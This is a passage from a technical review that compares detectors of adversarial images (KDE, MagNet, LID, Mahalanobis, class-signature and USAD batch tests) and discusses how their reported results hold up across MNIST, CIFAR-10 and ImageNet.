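Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Effect of Image Transformation in Adversarial Detection*, compared many transformations on 1,800 ImageNet photographs and 600 adversarial images from each of the CW, FGSM and BIM attacks. They used one classifier, Inception V3, and concluded that no single transformation reliably detects every kind of attack. This is a warning for any detector with one fixed transformation, but it concerns detection across attacks, not across datasets.

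No independent study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested VisionGuard, or JPEG at one fixed quality as a detector, on all three datasets. *A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison* (2025) is similar in that it compares images with JPEG2000 copies, but it retrains the network on compressed images.

The most similar recent experiment uses a median filter. Kim, Kim and Woo (2026), in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, measured how far the filter shifted the output of six programs that recognise fake images. All six use the same CLIP model, fine-tuned in different ways. With one program, the shift separated four kinds of adversarial images from clean ones with an AUC of 81–98%. The method worked less broadly with each of the other five, so even networks with a common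 origin can respond differently to the same transformation.

Kim and colleagues also found that the signal collapsed at a JPEG quality of 70. This matters for VisionGuard because many images have already been JPEG-compressed when a classifier receives them. That earlier compression may remove the fine noise that compression at quality 92 would otherwise disturb, leaving the detector little to detect. This is harmless if the first compression restores the correct label, but an attack that survives the first may well survive the second. Kantaros and colleagues report no test on previously compressed adversarial images.

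## Kernel density and MagNet: detectors built from the training set

Kantaros and colleagues compared VisionGuard, which stores nothing from the training set, with two detectors that store information derived from it. Kernel density estimation (KDE) stores a record of the classifier's response to each training image. MagNet stores an extra network trained to copy clean images. Both methods rely on the assumption that clean images fill only a small region of the space of all possible images, and that an attack usually pushes an image out of that region.

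### Kernel density: how unusual an image is for its predicted class

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, proposed KDE as a detector. It uses the classifier's last hidden layer, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features. The network computes its logits from these features, so images of the same class tend to have similar ones. Before the detector can work, someone has to run the classifier on every training image and store the features. The detector then handles a new image x as follows:

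1. Run the classifier on x and keep the predicted class t and the features φ(x).
2. Measure the distance from φ(x) to the stored features φ(xᵢ) of each of the n training images in class t.
3. Compute the density K(x) = (1/n) · Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²).
4. Flag the image if its score, −ln K(x), exceeds a threshold.

A training image with nearly the same features as x adds almost 1 to the sum, and one with very different features adds almost nothing. If an attacker has altered a picture of a cat so that the classifier labels it "dog", the detector compares it with training images of dogs. The picture should look unusual among them, even if the classifier is confident.

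Feinman and colleagues apply kernel density estimation to features without dividing by n, the number of training images in the class. This hardly matters within one dataset if the classes are about equally large. But an MNIST class has about 6,000 training images and an ImageNet class about 1,200, so the scores would differ by ln 5, or 1.6, between the two datasets even with everything else equal.

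The bandwidth σ sets how close a training image has to be to a new image to count toward its score. In an invented example, each image has a single feature, and the four training images in the class "dog" have the values 0, 1, 9 and 10, perhaps because the class contains two breeds. The table gives the scores of three new images that the classifier labels "dog".

| Image | Feature | σ = 0.1 | σ = 1 | σ = 10 |
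|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, typical | 0.5 | 25.7 | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| Clean, less typical | 2 | 101.4 | 2.34 | 0.26 |
| Adversarial | 5 | 1,601 | 16.7 | 0.20 |

With σ = 1, the typical image is 0.5 away from two training images, so its density is about 2 · e^(−0.25) / 4 = 0.39 and its score is 0.94. The adversarial image scores far higher, so any threshold between 2.34 and 16.7 separates it from the clean ones.

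With σ = 10, the order reverses and the adversarial image looks the most normal. A very large bandwidth in effect measures the distance to the class average, which is 5 here, the same position as the adversarial image. With a very small bandwidth, only the nearest training image counts, and the scores of clean images spread widely. The density of a remote image can also be so small that 64-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero, as it does with e^(−1600), so all sufficiently remote images get the same score.

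The best bandwidth differs greatly between datasets. In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) found that the highest average AUC came from a bandwidth of 3.79 for MNIST, 0.26 for CIFAR-10 and 1.0 for SVHN, a collection of small photographs of house numbers. Each dataset had its own network, and the scale of the features differs between networks, so there is no reason to expect one bandwidth to suit them all. Tuning the bandwidth by AUC also requires adversarial images. Feinman and colleagues mention choosing the bandwidth that makes the training images most probable, which requires no other images.

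#### Results on small images

Feinman and colleagues measured how often an attack lowered an image's density below the original's. Depending on the attack, this happened for 90.5–98.5% of MNIST images and 70.1–98.8% of CIFAR-10 images. FGSM had the lowest rate on CIFAR-10.

They combined the density with a second measure, which was how much the classifier's outputs varied over 50 runs with randomly chosen neurons switched off. The combined detector had an AUC of 92.6% on MNIST and 85.5% on CIFAR-10. It learned how to weigh the two measures from adversarial images made with the same attacks as in the test, an advantage it would not have against an unknown attack.

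Ma and colleagues published figures for the density alone. These are AUCs for a classifier trained on each attack in turn:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 78.1% | 64.9% |
| BIM, stopping when the label changes | 98.1% | 68.4% |
| BIM, 50 steps | 98.6% | 98.7% |
| JSMA | 68.8% | 85.8% |
| CW | 95.2% | 91.4% |

On CIFAR-10, KDE detected nearly all BIM images when the attack ran for 50 steps but did much worse when it stopped at the class boundary. An attack that continues far past the boundary may produce features more extreme than those of any training image. If so, KDE is partly detecting that the attack went further than necessary to change the predicted class.

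### MagNet: a learned transformation

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) trains an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, only on clean images. The autoencoder should therefore copy clean images well and adversarial ones less well. MagNet uses the copy in three ways.

- **Reconstruction error.** The detector computes ‖x − ae(x)‖, the distance between the image x and its copy ae(x), with the L1 or L2 norm. This step doesn't involve the classifier.
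- **Change in output.** The detector runs the classifier on the image and on the copy and compares the outputs p and q. The score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, ½D(p, m) + ½D(q, m), where m is the average of p and q and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence.
- **Repair.** If no detector flags the image, the classifier labels the copy instead of the original.

MagNet transforms images to detect adversarial ones, as VisionGuard does, but it learns its transformation from the training data. Meng and Chen found that the resulting change in the network's output was hard to see when the output was confident, so they divide the logits by a "temperature" before applying softmax. Suppose there are two classes and the transformation reduces the gap between their logits from 20 to 12. The ordinary probability of the leading class stays above 99.999%, but with a temperature of 10 it falls from 88%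 to 77%, which a detector can easily detect.

MagNet needs no adversarial images. Its thresholds are set on clean validation images to give a false positive rate of at most 0.1% per detector on MNIST and 0.5% or 1% on CIFAR-10.

On MNIST, MagNet had two detectors based on reconstruction error, with autoencoders of different designs. On CIFAR-10, it had one such detector and two that measured changes in output at temperatures of 10 and 40. Meng and Chen trained the CIFAR-10 autoencoder on noisy images for four times as many passes. They therefore had to redesign parts of the detector, as well as retrain it, to move from digits to photographs.

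The MagNet results count an attack as defeated if a detector flags the image or the classifier labels the repaired copy correctly, so they do not give a detection rate for the whole system. By this measure, MagNet defeated more than 99% of the images from nine of ten attacks on MNIST, and 92% from the L0 version of CW. On CIFAR-10 the figures ranged from 76.3% to 100%. Some attacks were weak even without a defence. The undefended MNIST classifier correctly labelled 96.8% of the images from the mildest FGSM attack. On clean images, MagNet reduced accuracy from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10.

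Xu and colleagues compared MagNet with feature squeezing at equal false positive rates. MagNet detected more adversarial images on MNIST (91.77%, compared with 69.08% for feature squeezing) but fewer on CIFAR-10 (50.36%, compared with 60.87%). Feature squeezing's detection rates here are well below those that Xu and colleagues reported at a target of 5% false positives, so the false positive rates used here were probably below 5%.

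### Two other ways to use stored clean images

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how an image's neighbours are spaced, while KDE measures how close they are. Ma and colleagues take the distances r₁ to r_k from an image to its k nearest neighbours in a batch of 100 clean training images and compute LID = −1 / ((1/k) · Σ ln(rᵢ/r_k)). Neighbours at distances of 1, 2 and 4 give an LID of 1.4, and neighbours at 3, 3.5 and 4 give 7.1. The idea is that an adversarial image lies just outside the region of clean images and has neighbours in many directions at similar distances, which raises its LID. The detector computes LID at every layer of the network and combines the values with a classifier trained on clean, noisy and adversarial images. It had a higher AUC than KDE against all five attacks in the table above, at 92–99.8% on MNIST and 82–99.8% on CIFAR-10. A k of 20 was best on both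 datasets, so this setting carried over better than KDE's bandwidth. But *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) found on the same two datasets that LID was ineffective when the attacker had made the images with a different network.

The Mahalanobis detector replaces the stored images with a summary of each class. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) computes the average features μ of each class and one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, that describes how features vary around those averages. The distance to a class is (φ(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ), and the detector uses the nearest class. This distance adapts to the scale of the features, so it needs no bandwidth. For example, a deviation of 2 counts as 4 in a direction where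 features have a standard deviation of 1, but as 0.25 where they have a standard deviation of 4. The method also adjusts the image slightly to reduce its distance and combines several layers, with weights learned from adversarial images. With a ResNet on CIFAR-10, the AUC was 92–99.9% over four attacks. When the detector learned its weights from FGSM images alone, the AUC was 94% against CW and 78% against DeepFool. Lee and colleagues tested adversarial images on CIFAR-10, SVHN and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

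### The comparison on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Kantaros and colleagues tested KDE and MagNet on the same networks and attacks as VisionGuard, using code from the detectors' designers. The table gives the average AUC over the settings of each attack.

| Attack | KDE, MNIST | KDE, CIFAR-10 | KDE, ImageNet | MagNet, MNIST | MagNet, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 77% | 88% | 47% | 64% | 87% |
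| PGD | 84% | 96% | 46% | 83% | 94% |
| JSMA | 76% | 95% | – | 79% | 94% |
| CW | 88% | 89% | 50% | 96% | 89% |
| Mean over all settings | 81% | 92% | 48% | 79% | 91% |

JPEG at quality 92 averaged 82% on MNIST, 87% on CIFAR-10 and 95% on ImageNet. KDE was about level with JPEG on MNIST and better on CIFAR-10, but no better than guessing on ImageNet. MagNet has no ImageNet result because Kantaros and colleagues could not finish training an autoencoder within two weeks.

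On small images, KDE performed best in the settings where compression performed worst. As the size of FGSM changes on MNIST grew from 0.01 to 0.2, KDE's AUC rose from 56% to 92%, while JPEG's AUC was only 57% at 0.2. KDE can detect an attack that compression doesn't disrupt, as long as the image's features are unusual.

MagNet did better on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST in this comparison, but Xu and colleagues found that it did much worse on CIFAR-10. The two groups used different networks and measures, and Kantaros and colleagues also counted failed attacks as adversarial images, which affects the MNIST results most.

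#### How far to trust the ImageNet result

The evidence that KDE fails on ImageNet comes from one experiment by the designers of a competing detector. They had little reason to tune KDE, and its code was written for small images. They don't report what bandwidth they used.

Nine of the ten AUCs are between 43% and 48%. With about 4,000 images, chance alone would rarely move an AUC more than two points from 50%, which suggests that the cause was not simply a lack of signal. KDE seems to have scored adversarial images as slightly more typical of their predicted class than clean ones. That is possible because an attack pushes an image towards the wrong class. When Feinman and colleagues ran BIM on MNIST, the density for the wrong class rose as the attack went on. But on MNIST the density usually stayed below that of a clean image, and nobody has explained why ImageNet should differ.

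It is also unclear which images KDE used. Kantaros and colleagues write that they treated ImageNet's validation set as the training set because it has labels. They may have meant "test set", since the training images also have labels and they report extracting features from 1.2 million images. If KDE used the 50,000 validation images, it had only 50 examples per class.

The file sizes raise a further doubt, because they seem too small to hold the last hidden layer's outputs for every training image. KDE took up 5.1 MB for MNIST, 4.2 MB for CIFAR-10 and about 4.8 GB for ImageNet, which is about 84 bytes per training image on the two small datasets and 4,000 bytes on ImageNet. In the usual 4-byte format, the 64 neurons in the MNIST network's last hidden layer would take 256 bytes per image, and the 2,048 in ResNet-50's would take 8,192.

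The sizes fit the networks' class outputs better. Ten 8-byte numbers take 80 bytes, and a thousand 4-byte numbers take 4,000. This is an inference, and it assumes a different number format on ImageNet than on the small datasets. Using class outputs would not be odd, because the survey by Wiyatno and colleagues describes KDE as working on logits. But the ImageNet result would then be for a different version of KDE than the one Feinman and colleagues proposed.

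### The dispute over KDE on CIFAR-10

Kantaros and colleagues point out that their good results on CIFAR-10 contradict an earlier study. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, reported that KDE could detect their attack on MNIST but performed poorly on CIFAR-10. Other groups' results are divided too. These are AUCs against CW attacks on CIFAR-10:

| Test | What the detector used | Classifier | AUC |
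|---|---|---|---|
| Feinman and colleagues | Density and variation of outputs | 12-layer network, 82.6% accurate | 92% |
| Ma and colleagues | Density | 12-layer network, 84.6% accurate | 91% |
| Lee and colleagues | Density and highest probability | DenseNet | 59% |
| Lee and colleagues | Density and highest probability | ResNet | 56% |
| Kantaros and colleagues | Density | ResNet-56, 93.7% accurate | 87–90% |

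The two older networks gave high figures, while Lee and colleagues' more modern ones were close to guessing. Carlini and Wagner also used a ResNet, with an accuracy of 91.5%. But Kantaros and colleagues obtained a high AUC with a ResNet, so the type of network doesn't explain the split.

The attacks differed too. Feinman and colleagues used the L0 version of CW, which makes large changes to a few pixels. Their average change had an L2 size of 2.70, over nine times what Xu and colleagues measured for the L2 version on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner used the L2 version, which searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier. A smaller change may leave the features closer to those of clean images. Kantaros and colleagues don't give the size of their CW changes, so it isn't clear which kind theirs resembled.

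The contradiction may therefore be smaller than it looks. KDE probably works on CIFAR-10 for some CW attacks and networks but not others. Testing one network against both versions of the attack would help settle this.

After breaking ten detectors, Carlini and Wagner concluded more generally that results on MNIST alone are a poor guide to other datasets. Two of the ten made informed attacks noticeably harder, but only on simple datasets.

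Kantaros and colleagues describe how an informed attacker can defeat KDE in two stages, first with an ordinary CW attack and then with a second one that raises the density to an acceptable level. MagNet's repair step is no safer. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 0% when Meng and Chen gave the CW attack access to the autoencoder.

LID did better when its designers, Ma and colleagues, tested it against an informed attack, which failed at least 95.7% of the time. But they had simply added LID to the attack's objective, and Carlini and Wagner warn that the most obvious way to write such an attack often makes a detector look stronger than it is.

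### Possible causes of the failure on ImageNet

Lee and colleagues' results on CIFAR-100 are evidence against attributing the difficulty with ImageNet to its 1,000 classes, compared with ten in each of the other two datasets. More classes usually means fewer examples of each, which makes a density estimate less reliable. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10 and a tenth as many training images in each. Its 500 images per class are fewer than half as many as ImageNet has. Yet their KDE-based detector did not do clearly worse on CIFAR-100. Averaged over four attacks, it scored 76% on CIFAR-100 and 77% on CIFAR-10 with a DenseNet, and 83% and 75% with a ResNet. A thousand classes may still be different, especially as many of ImageNet's are closely related breeds of dog.

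The number of features, together with the bandwidth, is a more likely cause. The squared distance in the formula is a sum over all features. If every feature varies independently and by the same amount, going from 10 features to 1,000 makes the typical squared distance 100 times as large. A bandwidth that gave a typical term of e^(−1) would then give e^(−100), and the density would depend almost entirely on the nearest training image. A bandwidth ten times as large would bring the typical term back to e^(−1).

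Distances also become more alike as features are added. Under the same assumptions and with normally distributed features, squared distances vary by about 45% around their average with 10 features and by 4.5% with 1,000. This makes near and far training images harder to tell apart at any bandwidth. Real features are strongly correlated, which weakens the effect. Running KDE on ImageNet at a range of bandwidths would show how much of the failure was due to tuning, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

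#### Cost is a separate problem

KDE did run on ImageNet, so its time and memory requirements cannot explain its low AUC. Extracting the features took about 36 hours, or 0.11 seconds per image, which is roughly the time it takes to run the classifier once on each training image. This only has to happen once per classifier. Checking a new image takes little time by comparison, because KDE compares it only with the 1,200 or so images in its predicted class. The 4.8 GB would fit easily on a server but could be too much for a small camera, the kind of device Kantaros and colleagues have in mind.

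Storing a summary of each class would take far less space than storing something for every training image. The Mahalanobis detector does this with class averages and one covariance matrix. For ResNet-50's 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, these come to about 25 MB for a single layer in 4-byte numbers.

For MagNet, by contrast, the two-week limit shows that training was slow, but not how well the finished detector would work. Its CIFAR-10 autoencoder has only three layers and at most a few hundred weights, and takes up 16 KB. Training takes so long because of the amount of data. Meng and Chen trained the autoencoder for 400 passes over 45,000 small pictures, and the same number of passes over ImageNet would mean processing about 1,300 times as many pixels. Kantaros and colleagues don't say which design or how many passes they tried. Training on a sample of the images or stopping sooner would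 take less time, although a network that small might not copy large photographs well enough to be useful.

#### When the new images differ from the training set

A detector that flags unusual images will also flag unusual clean images. Lee and colleagues intended this and designed their score to catch both adversarial images and images from outside the training distribution. In one test, they set up the Mahalanobis detector for CIFAR-10 using only clean and FGSM images. At a threshold that flagged 5% of clean CIFAR-10 images, it flagged 76% of clean SVHN images with a ResNet and 90% with a DenseNet.

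A CIFAR-10 classifier has no correct label for a house number, so an alarm is useful there. An alarm on a car or a dog photographed in fog or with a new camera would be a false positive. House numbers are an extreme change, and the test doesn't show how the detector would react to milder ones. A threshold set on the training distribution may give far more false alarms once the detector is in use. Compression can have this problem too, but it compares the image with a copy of itself instead of with stored images.

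KDE, MagNet, LID and the Mahalanobis detector can't be set up as published without a training set. There may be no training set available when a company uses a classifier that someone else trained on private images, or when a robot works in surroundings that no dataset covers. Newly collected clean images could replace the training set, but KDE and the Mahalanobis detector would also need a class label for each image. MagNet would need no labels, but it would need enough images to train an autoencoder.

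## Class signatures and two-sample tests: what stored clean data still require

Two newer detectors also store clean data but use it differently from KDE and MagNet. One keeps a statistical signature of each class, and the other compares a batch of incoming images with as few as 50 clean ones.

### Class signatures and a second network

*Attack Agnostic Statistical Method for Adversarial Detection* (Saha, 2019) compares the features of a test image with the distribution of features in its class, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. *A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison* (Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas, October 2025) adds compression to this idea. The original classifier receives the image, and a second network receives a JPEG2000 copy. The second network is the same classifier retrained on compressed images, so it handles compression better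 than the original would.

The table gives the accuracy of both networks on clean images and on FGSM images with a change of 0.02, or about five grey levels.

| Network and images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 50 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, clean | 85.63% | 82.34% | 78.98% |
| Second, clean | 83.65% | 79.86% | 73.47% |
| Original, FGSM | 62.72% | 53.92% | 51.65% |
| Second, FGSM | 81.59% | 71.82% | 67.44% |

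The paper's text gives higher accuracies on clean CIFAR-10 images, 91.39% and 90.27%, without explaining the difference.

Before the detector can work, it needs a signature for each class:

1. Draw a random sample of clean test images and one of clean training images, all from the class.
2. Split the test sample into small groups and average the features in each group. Measure the Kullback-Leibler divergence, averaged over both directions, between each group's average and the average of the training sample.
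3. Swap the two samples and repeat, which gives a second list of divergences.
4. Compare the lists with the Mann-Whitney U test, which checks whether the values in one list tend to be larger. The result is a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if both lists came from the same distribution.
5. Repeat the whole procedure 50 times. The p-values form the signature.

For a new image, the detector creates a small sample by adding random noise to make several slightly different copies. It compares this sample with stored images from each class and measures how far the result is from the class's signature. Each network produces a list with one distance per class, and the score is the Euclidean distance between the two lists. The lists should nearly agree for a clean image, but for an adversarial image, compression should move the second network's list back towards the true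 class.

The detection rates are high for every attack. Square is the random search mentioned earlier, and Elastic Net resembles CW but also limits the sum of the absolute changes.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 50 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| PGD | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Square | 98.0% | 100% | 99.5% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 97.5% | 99.5% |
| Elastic Net | 98.9% | 97.3% | 97.8% |
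| CW | 97.8% | 99.5% | 97.1% |
| JSMA | 98.6% | 98.1% | 97.0% |

The FGSM row is odd because the original network still labelled 62.72% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, yet the detector flagged all 10,000. If both tests used the same attack strength, the detector must react to the altered pixels even when the attack fails. It might also react to ordinary camera noise, but Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas report no test with random noise of the same size. They also report no attack by someone who knows the detector and no test without the signatures, so it is unclear how much the signatures add to a direct comparison of the two networks.

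#### What they fixed and what they computed again

For CIFAR-10, Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas chose a threshold of 5, somewhat above the scores of all 10,000 clean test images. A new clean image from the same source would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring higher than all of 10,000 others, so a very low false positive rate is plausible for such images. This estimate does not extend to clean images from a different source. Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas also chose the threshold to give good results on adversarial images.

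The procedure stayed the same across datasets, and apparently so did the compression setting, a "quality factor" of 80%. That setting is hard to reproduce because JPEG2000 has no standard quality scale, many programs take a compression ratio or a signal-to-noise ratio instead, and the paper doesn't name the program used.

The transformation was the same for every dataset, but each dataset needed its own second network, signatures and threshold. The signatures for CIFAR-10 came from 10,000 training images, a fifth of the training set, but the second network was retrained on a compressed copy of that set. The method therefore needs at least as much data as KDE, and its signatures also need class labels.

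The thresholds were 5 for CIFAR-10, 8.3 for CIFAR-100 and 8.7 for the ImageNet subset. Part of the increase may come from the number of classes. The score is a distance between lists with one entry per class, so if each entry differed by about the same amount, the score would grow with the square root of the number of classes. Dividing each threshold by that square root gives 1.58, 0.83 and 1.23, which are proportionally no closer together than the originals, so the number of classes isn't enough to convert a threshold from one dataset to another in this simple way.

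The third dataset is also easier to handle than full ImageNet. The paper calls it a subset of ImageNet in one place and of TinyImageNet, whose images are only 64 by 64 pixels, in another. It has 50 classes. With full ImageNet's 1,000, the detector would have to make twenty times as many class comparisons for each image, and nobody seems to have tested whether the scores would still separate adversarial images from clean ones.

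### Testing a batch with a few clean images

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, June 2026) needs far fewer stored images because it judges images in batches. It tests whether a batch of incoming images and a reference set of clean ones could come from the same distribution.

A two-sample test compares a statistic that measures how different two sets are with a threshold. A permutation test finds the threshold by pooling the sets, dividing the pool at random many times and recomputing the statistic each time. If the real division gives a larger value than 95% of the random ones, the test rejects the hypothesis that both sets come from the same distribution. A clean batch from the reference distribution then has at most a 5% chance of raising a false alarm.

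Suppose each image has a single feature, with values 1, 2 and 3 for the clean images and 7, 8 and 9 for the incoming ones. The averages differ by 6. There are 20 ways to divide the six values into two groups of three, and two of them, the real division and its mirror image, give a difference of 6. That is 10% of the divisions, so the test can't reject at the 5% level even though the groups don't overlap. With four images in each group and still no overlap, two of the 70 divisions, or 2.9%, would be as extreme, and the test would reject.

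Test power is the share of adversarial batches that the test flags. It corresponds to a detection rate for batches at a fixed false positive rate, here 5%.

#### Two statistics for adversarial batches

Earlier tests of this kind mostly used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how similar images are within each set with how similar they are across the two sets. Zhou and colleagues found that MMD needs large batches because it detects a shift in the average more readily than a change in spread. They replaced it with two statistics computed from the classifier's features.

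**Variance discrepancy (VD)** compares how spread out the features are in two sets of images. For each set, V is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of different images. The similarity falls from 1 towards 0 as the images' features move apart. The statistic is the squared difference (V₁ − V₂)². If the average similarity is 0.60 for pairs of clean images and 0.75 for pairs of adversarial images, the values of V are 0.40 and 0.25 and the statistic is 0.0225. Because the difference is squared, the statistic is positive whether the adversarial images are more or less spread out than the clean ones.

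**Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD)** is closer to the transformation-based detectors. It adds random noise to each image 200 times, with a standard deviation of one grey level, and records in a covariance matrix how the features vary. It then compares the batch's matrices with those from the reference set. Like VisionGuard, it is based on the idea that a small disturbance should affect adversarial images differently from clean ones. However, a batch of 50 images needs 10,000 runs of the classifier, compared with 100 for VisionGuard.

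USAD combines the two statistics as vᵀΣ⁻¹v, where v contains both statistics and Σ is their covariance matrix when both sets are clean. Including Σ⁻¹ keeps the detector from counting evidence shared by the two statistics twice.

#### Results by dataset and attack size

The table gives the test power of USAD for batches of 50 adversarial images. The classifiers are ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The column headings give the largest allowed change to a pixel, in grey levels. AutoAttack is a standard combination of four attacks.

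| Attack | CIFAR-10, 1 | CIFAR-10, 2 | CIFAR-10, 4 | ImageNet, 1 | ImageNet, 2 | ImageNet, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 29.8% | 100% | 100% | 74.8% | 99.8% | 100% |
| BIM | 21.9% | 98.5% | 100% | 19.6% | 63.4% | 98.9% |
| CW | 52.8% | 85.0% | 100% | 64.0% | 98.0% | 100% |
| FGSM | 81.0% | 84.2% | 98.7% | 13.5% | 31.2% | 96.6% |
| PGD | 66.3% | 92.5% | 100% | 21.7% | 81.3% | 99.4% |

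USAD detects attacks of four grey levels on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For weaker attacks, its results depend on the combination of dataset and attack. FGSM at one grey level is the easiest attack for USAD to detect on CIFAR-10 and the hardest on ImageNet. VisionGuard, by contrast, had a higher AUC against FGSM on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

The network matters at least as much as the dataset. When Zhou and colleagues replaced ResNet-50 with ViT-B-16, a transformer, the test's power on ImageNet was 100% for all five attacks at one grey level. With ResNet-50 it had been between 13.5% and 74.8%.

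The small reported errors also understate the uncertainty in the figures for weak attacks. On ImageNet, every batch came from the same 500 attacked photographs, so the 1,000 repetitions reused each picture many times. On CIFAR-10, the power against PGD at two grey levels was 92.5% in the table but 78% in another experiment in the paper, even though that experiment used a larger reference set.

USAD also needs fewer images than earlier tests. Against PGD at four grey levels on CIFAR-10, its power was 100% with a batch of 10 images, while an MMD test on the same features reached 29% with 10 images and 83% with 50.

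An informed attacker can lower these figures. When Zhou and colleagues added the detector's statistic to the objective of PGD, power at four grey levels fell to 81.8% with 10 images but stayed at 99.8% or higher with 20 or more. A CW attack designed to make very small changes was harder to detect, and USAD caught only 44.8% of batches even with 50 images in each. This was still better than a recent single-image detector, which caught no images from the same kind of attack.

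#### What USAD still needs from a new dataset

The reference sets in these tests contained 50 or 100 clean images, and USAD needs neither class labels nor training. The permutation test computes a new threshold from the data, so USAD doesn't store a fixed one. The chosen false positive rate carries over between datasets, which is more useful than carrying over a fixed threshold, but this requires reference images that match what the system will receive and access to the classifier's features.

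### Why a verdict on a batch is not a verdict on an image

A two-sample test can have high power even when the signal in each image is weak. Suppose the scores of clean and adversarial images follow bell curves of equal width whose centres are half a standard deviation apart. The AUC for single images is then 64%, and a detector with a 5% false positive rate catches 13% of the adversarial ones. At the same false positive rate, a test that compares the average score of 50 adversarial images with that of 50 clean ones detects about 80% of adversarial batches, because averaging reduces the random variation but leaves the difference between the centres unchanged.

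The table's power figure for USAD is therefore not comparable with the AUCs for VisionGuard or KDE. Flagging a batch also doesn't identify which images in it are adversarial. Zhou and colleagues show how to rank images by their contribution to the statistic, but the false-alarm guarantee applies only to the batch.

Adversarial images are harder to detect when the batch also contains clean ones. The next table shows how often USAD rejected CIFAR-10 batches in which only some images were adversarial. The attack was PGD at eight grey levels, twice the four at which USAD rejected every fully adversarial batch.

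| Adversarial share | Batch of 50 | Batch of 200 | Batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.0% | 88.9% | 96.1% |
| 5% | 15.0% | 31.9% | 39.6% |
| 2% | 5.0% | 9.4% | 11.1% |

USAD flagged 5.0% of batches with one adversarial image among 50, the rate expected for clean batches. Larger batches help, but the size of the reference set limits the gain. For n reference images and m incoming ones, the precision of the test depends on nm/(n + m). With 100 reference images, this is 33 for a batch of 50 and only 91 for a batch of 1,000. According to the analysis in *USAD*, when the adversarial share halves, nm/(n + m) must be about four times as large to keep the same power.

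In the earlier example of 10 adversarial images among 10,000, dividing the images into batches of 50 gives 200 batches, of which at most 10 contain an adversarial image. USAD would raise about ten false alarms and probably miss nearly all the attacks. It is better suited to a burst of attacks, such as one user sending many altered images in a row, or to a video in which the attacker has altered many frames. On 65 videos from two classes of human actions, Zhou and colleagues detected 81.5% of the attacks from clips of 40 frames, with no false alarms.

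### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Another way to avoid collecting data is to train a detector on one dataset and use it unchanged on another. Agarwal, Goswami and colleagues (2022) designed such a detector in *DAMAD*, combining an autoencoder's features with texture statistics from a convolutional network. They evaluated it on nearly a quarter of a million clean and adversarial images from MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and three face datasets, including tests with different datasets for training and testing. They call it agnostic to the database, attack and model, and describe it as effective in these tests.

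The choice of training set probably matters, because such a detector has to learn which patterns occur in clean images. ImageNet contains fur, gravel, lettering and thousands of other textures, so a detector trained on it is unlikely to treat a new photograph as unusual. A detector trained only on digits against a plain background might treat almost any photograph as noise. Moving from one set of photographs to another is therefore a smaller step than moving from MNIST to ImageNet, where the size, colours and content all change.

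*Adversarial Detection without Model Information* (2022) describes detectors trained with one network, such as MobileNet-v2 or ResNet18, that still performed well when the attack images came from another. Such detectors also flag Gaussian noise, which the paper counts as an attack. Flagging noise would be a drawback for a camera that takes noisy pictures at night.

### When clean images no longer match the stored ones

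The Mahalanobis detector for CIFAR-10 flagged most clean images of house numbers. A new camera or a new class could cause false alarms in the same way, and so could resizing, which removes or smooths fine detail.

Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of a much milder change. They used CIFAR-10 images as the reference set and tested clean batches from CIFAR-10.1, a later collection of photographs that other researchers assembled to resemble CIFAR-10, with the same classes and image size. At a nominal false positive rate of 5%, PCD flagged 7.77% of these batches, about one and a half times the nominal rate, and VD flagged 9.75%, nearly twice the nominal rate.

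Larger samples would cause more false alarms, because they also make the test better at detecting harmless differences. If the estimate of VD's difference in spread is roughly normal, going from 100 reference images and a batch of 50 to 1,000 reference images and a batch of 1,000 would raise the false alarm rate on CIFAR-10.1 from about 10% to about 70%. This is only a rough extrapolation, but it shows a conflict between detecting diluted attacks and tolerating small changes in clean data.

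The adversarial batches remained easy to tell apart from CIFAR-10.1. When Zhou and colleagues raised the thresholds until only 1% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches exceeded them, PCD still detected 99.57% of the PGD batches at four grey levels and VD detected 99.93%. They suggest testing whether two distributions are close enough instead of exactly equal. The operator would then have to decide how much change is acceptable, which requires clean examples of that change.

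The mix of classes can cause false alarms even if the camera and the set of classes stay the same. The 5% guarantee assumes that the images in a clean batch are independent draws from the reference distribution. If someone uploads 50 photographs of the same dog, their features will be much more alike than those of 50 random pictures, and VD is designed to detect such differences in spread.

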